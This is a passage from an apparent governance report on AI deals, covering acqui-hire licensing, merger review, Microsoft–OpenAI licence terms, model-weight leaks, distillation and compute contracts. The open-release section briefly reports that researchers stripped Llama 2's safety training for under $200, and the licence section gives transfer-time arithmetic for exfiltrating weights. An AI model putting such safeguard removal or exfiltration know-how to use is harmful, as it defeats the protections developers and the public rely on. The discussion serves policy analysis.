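The European Commission, which reviews the largest mergers in the European Union, also considered the deal a merger in substance. It concluded that Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in models and chatbots, and that Inflection had announced it would do something else (European Commission, 2024). But Inflection's revenue was below the EU's thresholds. European law lets member states refer smaller deals with wider effects to the Commission, so the Commission invited them to refer this one, and seven countries did.

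On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that a country could not refer a deal to the European Commission if it had no power to review that deal under its own law. All seven countries then withdrew their requests, and the Commission took no decision.

The Dutch competition authority, the ACM, had worried that Microsoft was removing an innovative newcomer. It later argued for a "call-in power", which would let it examine deals below the revenue thresholds if they looked harmful at first sight. The ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft* points out that startups often have low revenue but enormous value. Revenue thresholds therefore miss many of the AI companies whose teams the largest firms want most.

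Three authorities agreed that the deal was a merger, but only the CMA reached a verdict on it. Which of them could act depended on the size tests. Pi's small audience was enough for review in Britain, where it added to Microsoft's large share, but was too small for review in Germany.

### American law and Nvidia's deal with Groq

The United States has one law about notifying mergers and another about prohibiting them. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the government of large purchases of shares or assets and wait before completing them. Hiring people does not normally count as such a purchase. Nor does taking a non-exclusive licence, because the owner can still license others. But under the Act's regulations, officials must disregard any arrangement used to avoid notification and apply the rules to the substance of the deal.

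The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits purchases of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not the companies had to notify regulators. The government could use the Act against a licence-and-hire deal, but would first have to persuade a court that a licence and a group of resignations together amount to an acquisition.

Nvidia's deal with Groq may test both laws. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Groq designed chips for inference, which means running a model after training. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired several of its executives, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 9 September 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust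 review. The Department began its inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal, and it has formally asked Nvidia for information.

The Justice Department could seek fines if it concludes that Nvidia broke the law, but it probably won't force Nvidia to unwind the deal, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Fines alone would hardly deter a firm of Nvidia's size. The maximum penalty for failing to notify is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year of fines would cost about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of the $17 billion price reported by Reuters. Unwinding the deal would hurt Nvidia more, but it is hard to see how a court could do it. Nvidia's engineers have already learned from Groq's, and no court would order Ross and his colleagues back to their old jobs.

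Nvidia called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed", saying it promoted innovation, rewarded entrepreneurs and benefited consumers. Stanciuc observed that Nvidia was defending the result of the deal without addressing whether it chose the deal's structure to escape scrutiny. On that question, Nvidia can point out that the licence is non-exclusive, that Groq still exists, and that Groq's engineers may work where they like. All of this could be true even if Groq can no longer compete as it did before.

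The FTC, which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, has also looked at these deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that the agency was investigating whether Microsoft had designed the Inflection deal to avoid review, and a month later the FTC was reportedly asking Amazon about Adept. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine such deals for attempts to get around notification, but his statement sets no rule for what companies may do.

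Groq's shareholders may get an answer sooner. On 2 October 2026, two former Groq engineers who had held shares sued in Delaware. According to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*, they accuse the directors and a former officer of handing Groq's technology and workforce to Nvidia without holding a stockholder vote or trying to get the best price.

Their complaint also explains why some reports put the deal at $17 billion and others at $20 billion. According to the South Korean report *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전* (Kwon, 2026), about $17 billion went to Groq as a licence fee, on which it owed tax, and about $3 billion in Nvidia shares went to certain executives and employees. The plaintiffs say the structure cost ordinary shareholders billions and left them with little more than a shell company. Groq calls the suit baseless and says the deal brought substantial value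 to the company, its investors and its staff.

*Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) reports that Groq now plans to install Nvidia racks built on the technology it licensed out. Groq can still sell computing services as an Nvidia customer, but that does not replace the pressure it might have put on Nvidia as an independent chip designer.

How a buyer divides the money matters for governance whatever the court decides. The buyer can put more into the licence fee, which belongs to the company, or more into shares for the staff who move. Putting more into shares gives those staff a reason to favour the deal even when it is bad for everyone else, and it is their threat to leave that puts pressure on the board. On the plaintiffs' figures, about 15% of the total in Groq's deal went to staff as shares.

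Delaware law requires a stockholder vote before a company sells all or substantially all of its assets. If the court treats a licence and a mass departure of staff as such a sale, boards will need a vote for similar deals, and whoever holds the votes can refuse or set conditions. The complaint about price would be harder to bring against a public benefit corporation, whose board may turn down the highest bid.

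### Competition and safety

Competition authorities can judge a licence-and-hire deal by its substance rather than its legal form, as Britain's CMA and its German counterpart did. But the CMA describes its main duty as promoting competition for the benefit of consumers, and it examined Inflection as a competitor in chatbots and models, so it had no reason to ask whether Inflection's public purpose or safety commitments would survive. If it had found harm to competition, it could have opened a deeper investigation, but any remedy would have had to address that harm.

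Merger review could take safety into account indirectly. Competition authorities consider quality as well as price, so if customers chose a laboratory because its models were safer, losing that laboratory might count as a reduction in quality. The CMA considered Pi's emotional intelligence similarly. But many of the gravest risks from advanced AI fall on people who are not customers, and customers have little reason to pay more to protect them. An authority could therefore be correct under merger law to clear a deal that removed the only developer with a strict testing policy.

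The deals also have benefits. The prospect of a large reward makes founders more willing to start companies and investors more willing to fund them. Inflection was struggling, and without Microsoft's money its staff might have scattered and its investors might have recovered less. A non-exclusive licence leaves the startup free to offer the same technology to others. A team that could not raise enough money for compute may accomplish more at a firm with plenty of it.

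The claim that these deals spread skill is weaker. Knowledge spreads when engineers move between many small firms, but the seven deals described here took it to five of the world's largest technology companies. Wolters Kluwer cites *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power*, by Bar-Isaac and colleagues, which examines how firms can use such hiring to gain power over workers' pay. Each time a large company absorbs a startup, researchers who want to leave another large company have one fewer place to go. Over time this could weaken exit threats generally, including those of staff who object to something dangerous.

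A startup's board could use the licensing contract to protect some of the startup's commitments. Microsoft made its job offers depend on Inflection's waiver, which gave Inflection's board something to bargain with besides the technology. A board in that position could require the licensee to follow the startup's testing policy for any model that uses the licensed weights, and could end the licence if it does not. A licensee that has already made similar promises would lose little by agreeing. But the clause would cover only the licensed technology, and the CMA found that such technology soon loses its value unless a team keeps developing it. The clause would not apply to a new model that the team trained from scratch for its new employer.

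## Licences, leaks and open release of model weights

A licence to a model is permission to hold and use a copy of a file, and copying the file takes very little effort. If a developer stores each weight in one byte instead of two, a model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, takes up

10¹² × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8 × 10¹² bits

A fast office connection, carrying a billion bits a second, could move the whole model in about two and a quarter hours. A link ten times as fast, which is ordinary in a data centre, would need a little over 13 minutes. A developer can slow this down by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At a limit of one million bits a second, the transfer would take about 93 days, long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025.

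Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model and adapt it with further training, but they don't get the training data, the record of failed experiments, or the next version. They also need enough hardware to run it. A terabyte of weights takes up a terabyte of chip memory, roughly what a server with eight high-end AI chips provides, so a small team could rent enough for its own use. Serving millions of customers takes many thousands of chips.

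Unlike most thieves, a research team that has just resigned would know how to build a successor model, so a lawful copy of the weights is worth much more to that team than a stolen copy is to a thief.

### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract, which became public at the Musk trial, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This definition is hard to test, and the companies later tried a financial measure. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a press report on a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate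 all the profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI. Microsoft had access to the technology through 2030, and Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, describe a cut-off by OpenAI's board as the only risk to that access. The board could not have ended the licence in November 2023 to stop Microsoft from taking over the work, because few people would have accepted that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, met either definition of AGI.

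OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026 they confirmed that the licence was still exclusive and that the definition of AGI had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft (2026) announced a further amendment on 27 April. Most of the new terms weaken a board's ability to stop a release.

| Term | Effect on a board that wants to stop a release |
|---|---|
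| An independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI (2025) | Weakens it: the directors can no longer act alone |
| Microsoft has rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI (2025) | Weakens it: even a verified declaration leaves Microsoft with the models |
| Post-AGI models need "appropriate safety guardrails" (2025) | May strengthen it, depending on who decides what is appropriate |
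| Microsoft has rights to confidential research methods until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever comes first (2025) | Weakens it: Microsoft could continue work that OpenAI had stopped |
| Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other partners (2025) | Weakens it: OpenAI's refusal no longer keeps Microsoft out of the race |
| Compute thresholds apply if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declares it (2025) | Strengthens it slightly: the thresholds were far above the systems then in use |
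| Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive (2026) | Mixed: OpenAI can find other partners, but each could also host its staff |

The panel of outside experts has a reasonable purpose. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI early to escape the contract (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*), and the panel makes that harder. But it would also slow down a board that declared AGI in good faith, and the announcement sets no deadline for the panel's answer.

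The most important question for safety is what happens to a finished model that OpenAI's directors refuse to release. The October 2025 announcement is unclear on this. It counts models intended only for internal use as research and gives Microsoft rights to research until 2030 or verified AGI. Taken literally, this gives Microsoft rights to an unreleased model, though for a shorter time than to a released one. Nolan, however, understands the terms to mean that Microsoft gets neither the weights nor the core architecture of research models, but keeps both for production models until 2032.

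If Nolan is right, OpenAI's directors can keep a dangerous model away from Microsoft by never releasing it. On the literal reading, they can stop OpenAI from selling the model, but Microsoft still has rights to the same technology. The public terms also leave open whether Microsoft may offer its own customers a model that the directors have held back.

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before a safety review. Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, said in 2024 that the two companies' joint safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it. The test was small and caused no known disaster, but it shows that a partner with access to a model can skip a step that the developer's governance depends on.

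The April 2026 amendment seems to have removed most of what remained of the AGI clause. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's research rights, the exclusivity of its licence, and the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to host the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models. The amendment made the licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

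Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from that phrase that the AGI condition is gone. They are probably right about the payments, but the amendment doesn't mention the panel or the research rights, so a verified declaration of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods.

Microsoft has also begun to use its freedom to compete. Without the October deal, it could not have pursued AGI independently until 2030, according to The Decoder. By June 2026 it was building its own frontier models (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*), and it released more of its own models in November. Nadella told investors in April that Microsoft still had OpenAI's frontier models through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it" (eWeek, *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*).

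If OpenAI's staff again threatened to move to Microsoft, as they did in November 2023, Microsoft might offer them less, because it now has more researchers of its own and needs them less. But it could put them to work sooner, and the licence would let them continue with the models they had built. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft states that its research and product development do not materially depend on any single licence. This wording is standard, so it is weak evidence of how Microsoft would cope without OpenAI's models.

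### What a cloud company holds when it hosts a model

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out models that other companies developed. The cloud company's chips have to load a model's weights to run it, so the company needs a copy on its machines. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its model rental service, Amazon copies a developer's software into accounts that Amazon runs and the developer cannot enter. This protects customers' conversations from the developer, but it also means the developer depends on Amazon's contract and security to protect its weights.

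A company that hosts a developer's model normally may run it for paying customers but may not train on it, change it or give it to its own researchers. If the developer's staff all moved to the host, they would have no right to work on their old model, even though it was on the host's servers. A court order would probably stop the host from breaking these limits, because it is a large company with a known address and a lot to lose.

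| Arrangement | Who has the weights? | What may the other party do? | How can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet | The developer or its host | Send requests and use the answers | Switch off the account |
| Hosting | The cloud company | Run the model for customers | End the contract and require deletion |
| Broad licence | The licensee | Run the model, adapt it and build products | Only on the grounds in the licence |
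| Open release | Anyone who downloads them | Whatever the licence allows | It cannot recall the copies |

A developer can most easily withdraw access to a model that it provides over the internet, because it only has to stop answering requests. OpenAI planned to wind down its contract to supply models to Grok Build, a coding tool formerly called Cursor that now belongs to Musk's SpaceX. It reversed the plan in December 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026). Grok Build never had copies of the models, so it could not have kept using them if OpenAI had ended its access.

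Encryption can bring hosting closer to this position. Some chips can keep weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, so the host's staff cannot read them. If the developer or a trusted third party controls the keys, it can stop the model from running by withholding them. This protection depends on the chips being secure. A licensee that wants to adapt the model will also usually insist on fuller access.

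### Terms that could end a licence after a governance breach

A licence can include a condition that ends it if the licensee helps to defeat the developer's board. A court should be able to check whether the condition has been met without deciding who was right in the underlying dispute. For example, the licence might end if the licensee hires more than a tenth of the developer's researchers within a year of the board dismissing a chief executive, or releases a model that the board has formally held back. A condition such as "acting against the mission" would be much weaker, because the parties could argue for years over what it meant while the licensee kept using the model.

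Someone also has to be willing to enforce the clause, and the developer's managers won't be if they want to join the licensee. Replacing the board could also defeat the clause. OpenAI's departing directors appointed successors whom Microsoft had helped to vet, and those successors could have waived any such clause immediately. An outside trustee with its own right to end the licence would be harder to get around, provided the board could not dismiss the trustee or change the contract without the trustee's consent.

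The licensee still has the weights after its licence ends, so the contract needs to require deletion and allow inspections, or require that the weights stay encrypted under keys the trustee controls. Neither approach would remove what the licensee's engineers had learned or the models they had already built with the licensed one. The licence could cover those models too, but a partner that had spent billions on them would strongly oppose that term.

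When a bankrupt company tries to drop a licence it has granted, section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code generally lets the licensee keep using the technology as it stood at the start of the case, if it keeps paying. A walkout that bankrupted the developer might therefore leave its biggest licensee with the right to use its models, which directors would have to consider before letting the company fail.

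A partner has good reason to refuse all these terms, because it builds products on the model and needs to know that it can keep selling them. Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI instead lengthened Microsoft's rights to models and removed AGI as a reason to end them. A developer has the best chance of getting a lapse clause before it signs its first large deal, while it can still choose among partners, though it may have to accept less money in return.

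### Copies made without permission

A developer that shares weights with selected partners has to trust all of them not to leak the weights. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, a family of language models, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already passed them on.

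Adding licensees raises this risk quickly. If each of ten independent licensees has a one in a thousand chance of leaking a model, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%. With a thousand licensees, it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The French developer Mistral shared an early model with far fewer outsiders and still lost control of it. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a compressed version. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps to trace a file. Mensch didn't demand that the copy be taken down, and jokingly suggested that the user might credit Mistral. The model was an old one, so the leak did the company little harm. If a much more dangerous model leaked, a watermark could help to identify the person responsible, but it would not recover the copies.

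Criminal law can punish thieves, but it is slow. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors showed that between 2022 and 2023 he took more than two thousand pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with two Chinese technology companies. The pages contained designs for the machines that train models, but no model weights. The verdict came almost three years after the last theft, so anyone who had received the files could have been using them for years.

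In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the think tank RAND grades a developer's defences from one to five by the attackers they should stop. Level one should stop amateurs, level two professional hackers who make a modest effort, level three criminal gangs and insiders, and level four most operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Level five should hold even when one of those agencies makes the theft a top priority. RAND judged that reaching level five would take years of work and help from governments.

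These levels matter less for a mass walkout than for espionage. A large American company that hired a rival's staff could hardly build a public product on stolen weights, because the rival could sue and prosecutors might bring charges. Stolen weights are more useful to a government, a criminal group or a company that American courts cannot reach. A board that stops a release for safety reasons still has to consider these levels, since a model in storage can be stolen as easily as one on sale.

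### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The method has ordinary uses, such as making a small, cheap version of a company's large model. Distillation becomes a governance problem when a rival uses it against the model owner's wishes.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to write about 52,000 examples and trained the smallest LLaMA model on them, for less than $600 in total. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions in a similar style to the OpenAI model but made many more mistakes than the best systems.

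The accusations in 2026 concerned much larger efforts. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek was still trying to distil OpenAI's models.

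Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and both have an interest in tighter rules on Chinese AI. If Anthropic's figures are accurate, someone collected a great many answers, but the figures do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from them. If the exchanges averaged four kilobytes of text, all 16 million would total 64 gigabytes, which is small compared with the data developers use to train a frontier model. But the amount of text is a poor guide to its value, because good examples of difficult reasoning can be far more useful for training than ordinary web pages.

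American companies' terms of service forbid training other models on their models' answers, and the companies can close the accounts of customers who do so. Suing is harder, because the accused firms are abroad and it is unclear whether anyone owns the copyright in text that a model wrote. A board that permits access over the internet can still switch the model off, but it cannot take back what others have learned from its answers. If the board is worried about a particular ability, such as designing dangerous viruses, it has to decide whether to allow access before outsiders can use the model, or reliably block the relevant answers.

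### Open release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls who uses the model. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer again. Removing the file from the original website stops only new downloads from that site. Users can also undo some of the developer's safeguards. In 2023, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

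A board cannot reverse an open release of model weights. If it later finds a serious danger, it can warn people and publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. A board that has doubts therefore has a good reason to delay, because it loses only time by waiting. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI may publish the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, which the announcement does not specify.

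Open release also has benefits, which come from the same loss of control that worries a cautious board. Outside researchers can study the model without asking permission, and small companies can use it without depending on one supplier. Users are also harder to coerce, because the developer cannot threaten to cut them off.

Licences for open models vary widely. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, long common in ordinary software, allow almost any use as long as the user keeps certain notices. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence in 2025. Meta's stricter Llama licences require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission, and prohibit uses such as weapons development.

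Developers have rarely taken public action to enforce their licences' restrictions on use. In 2024 it emerged that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it. No developer appears to have won a court judgment against someone for using an open-weight model in a forbidden way.

Commercial terms may work better, because companies care about their reputations and future deals. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K2.5 model requires very successful products built on it to display the model's name. In March 2026, users discovered that Cursor had built a coding model on Kimi without mentioning it at launch. Cursor acknowledged this, and Moonshot said Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partner. Public embarrassment settled the matter within days, but it would have little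 effect on an army or a criminal group.

The legal basis for the restrictions is also uncertain. Copyright protects what people create, but a computer sets the weights automatically. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright may not protect weights. In that case a developer would have to rely mainly on contract, which binds people who agreed to the terms but may not bind someone who got the file from a third party.

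How much open release matters for exit threats depends on how good the open models are. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. In April 2026 Willison described DeepSeek's V4 as "almost on the frontier". By December 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models on sale and further behind the models that the leading American companies had not released.

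A team that leaves a frontier company today can therefore start with a free model only some months behind the company's own. This makes a licence to the company's weights less valuable, and the board's power to end that licence less useful. In the earlier invented example, staff with compute but no licence valued leaving at 50, and staff with both valued it at 85. If a free model supplied two-thirds of what the licence was worth to them, they would value leaving with compute alone at about 73, more than the 70 they would get by staying. Cancelling the licence would then no longer stop them, though they would still need someone to provide the compute.

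## Compute contracts and who can end them

Nobody can supply that compute as fast as a developer can copy its weights. In July 2026 Anthropic took a twenty-year lease on a data-centre site in Hawesville, Kentucky, with about 401 megawatts of power. The landlord, TeraWulf, will hand it over between late 2027 and early 2028, according to filings compared in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If each chip draws about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site could run about 200,000 chips.

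### Why compute is hard to move but possible to replace

A large data centre needs land, a grid connection, cooling and many chips, and a delay in any of these holds up the rest. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Spending more doesn't always shorten the wait. Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the capacity it rents from other firms would arrive late, as the newsletter writer Sean (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

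Software also ties a developer to particular chips. Engineers tune the most demanding parts of a training program to one chip design, and must rewrite much of that code to move from Nvidia's chips to Google's. Anthropic already uses chips from several makers, so it could move sooner than a company that has used only one maker's chips.

Rented capacity is easier to replace, but the replacement can cost more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which it told investors cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That was about half of its compute bill for the quarter. A company that loses a supplier can therefore find another if it can pay the premium and someone has spare chips. It can also sign long-term contracts quickly,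 even if the capacity takes years to arrive. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes how Anthropic had to do this because it hadn't anticipated the demand.

A team that walks out needs much less compute at first, because it has no customers to serve. It still needs enough to run experiments, and its access depends partly on what its old employer's contracts allow suppliers to do.

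### The clauses that decide who has power

An exclusivity clause stops a developer from buying compute elsewhere, which gives the supplier something close to a veto over the developer's growth. Microsoft had such a clause with OpenAI from 2019 until January 2025, when the two companies replaced it with a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI could then use another supplier only if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity itself. A right of first refusal is weaker than exclusivity, but the developer still has to show the supplier its plans before anyone else can bid.

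A minimum-payment clause requires a developer to pay for a set amount of compute even if it uses less. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. The clause protects the supplier's income, but it can also help a board during a walkout. As long as the company could pay, it would keep its right to the capacity it had reserved, and the supplier would have to find other chips for the staff who left.

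A termination clause sets out who can end the contract and on what grounds. Some clauses let either side leave without a reason after giving notice, and others require a serious breach by the other side. The length of the notice period matters because ninety days is long enough to move some work to another supplier but far too short to build a data centre.

An assignment clause usually requires a company to get the other side's consent before passing its contract to someone else, so staff who start their own firm can't take reserved capacity with them unless both their old employer and the supplier agree. But section 365(f) of the US Bankruptcy Code generally lets a bankrupt company transfer its contracts even if they forbid it. A developer bankrupted by a walkout might therefore sell its reserved capacity to the firm that hired its staff.

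A change-of-control clause lets a supplier or lender end a deal, or demand its money back, when someone new gains the power to direct the company. Some loan contracts treat a new board majority as a change of control unless the old directors approve the newcomers. In 2013, such a term would have required SandRidge Energy, an American oil company, to offer to buy back $4.3 billion of its notes if shareholders replaced its board without the directors' approval. In *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy*, a Delaware judge held that the directors had no good reason to withhold that approval. An AI company whose trust can replace most of its directors should check its loans for a similar term, because using that power could let lenders demand early repayment.

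An acceptable-use policy lists what customers may not do on a supplier's machines, and usually lets the supplier suspend their access quickly. A supplier could use this policy to stop dangerous work, but the supplier writes the policy and decides when to enforce it.

Suppliers may also lend a developer money or buy its shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Each quarter's interest adds to the debt. A billion dollars of rent paid this way would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years at 9%, and to $1.90 billion at 13%.

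Google's and Amazon's funding rewards growth more directly. In March 2026 Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion on request, subject to conditions that include Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months (Zinner 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Amazon promised up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded Google's revenue targets. But if its board stopped sales of a model, the company could miss those targets, and Google could then defer the money just as Anthropic's income was falling.

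### How OpenAI spread its compute across suppliers

In 2025 about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, its direct cost of serving customers, still went to Microsoft, according to press reports on its accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cites. But OpenAI had begun to buy elsewhere, and that year it signed three contracts worth a total of $22.4 billion with the cloud company CoreWeave and one worth about $300 billion with Oracle. In October it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Within a week OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of capacity from Amazon, and in February 2026 it added $100 billion to that contract.

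By November 2026 OpenAI's signed commitments came to $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Microsoft's share was about a third. If Microsoft had stopped supplying compute in 2023, OpenAI would have had nowhere else to run its models. If Microsoft stopped now, OpenAI would lose a large part of its capacity but could keep working.

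Oracle has the largest share, at about 41%, so OpenAI has partly swapped one dependence for another. Oracle is a less dangerous supplier for a board that fears a staff walkout, because it does not train frontier models and has less use for a research team. Oracle also depends on OpenAI, which accounts for all the commitments to Oracle in AIStockWire's tally.

These totals are weaker evidence of who can end the contracts. AIStockWire counts some contracts at their maximum value, and OpenAI has not disclosed the cancellation terms of most of its commitments. OpenAI may therefore have committed to much less than $730.4 billion, or it may be unable to cancel any of it.

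Spreading the work across suppliers also means more firms could host departing staff. Amazon had no contract with OpenAI in 2023, but it now has chips for OpenAI's work, experience running it and its own AI researchers.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's figures are more precise because a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its main obligations. They were confusing at first because the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 left the totals in its table of commitments blank, so readers added up what they could find. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Mowshowitz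 put all the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

The figures probably differ because they cover different commitments. The $417 billion of leases and the $475 billion of purchases add up to $892 billion, close to the $895.4 billion that Anthropic disclosed a week later and the later total of $900.9 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus kept the total at roughly $900 billion. So the October figure of $417 billion appears to cover only the leases, and "roughly $800 billion" was an early estimate that turned out somewhat low.

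Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments, which the total excludes because they depend on how much capacity arrives and when.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has promised | Until | How the contract can end early |
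|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Google seriously breaches it and does not put this right |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic can leave if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not put this right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | As with Amazon; Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
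| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either company can leave on 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The SpaceX contracts have changed since the companies announced them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year total. Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease and wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's."

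By October the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic expected to start paying in full once SpaceX delivered the last of the capacity in December. Both companies kept the 90-day right, but neither can use it as early as before. Either could have left by early November 2026 under the terms SpaceX described in June. The earliest exits are now in early April and at the end of May 2027, according to the timeline in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

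At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Sean calculates that its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined. The SpaceX contract, which is the easiest to end, may therefore be the largest by yearly spending, although Anthropic may buy more than the minimum from the other three. SpaceX is also a competitor because it owns xAI.

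PitchBook (2026), which analyses private investments, estimated before the October filing that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If that cost grew in line with the monthly fee, it would now be about $7 billion to $12 billion. SpaceX would lose a customer that provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because a split would be expensive for both companies, a sudden exit by either seems unlikely unless they quarrel over something more important than money.

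### What a six-month pause would cost

Using many suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to stop a developer, but the fixed payments the developer owes them also make a voluntary pause harder. A hypothetical developer earns $6 billion a month and spends $4 billion on compute, $3 billion of which is a minimum payment, and $1 billion on everything else. Its board decides to stop all sales for six months because the company has found a serious danger in its models.

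| Billions of dollars a month | Normal | Paused, with minimum payments | Paused, without minimum payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| Other costs | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Result | +1 | −4 | −1 |

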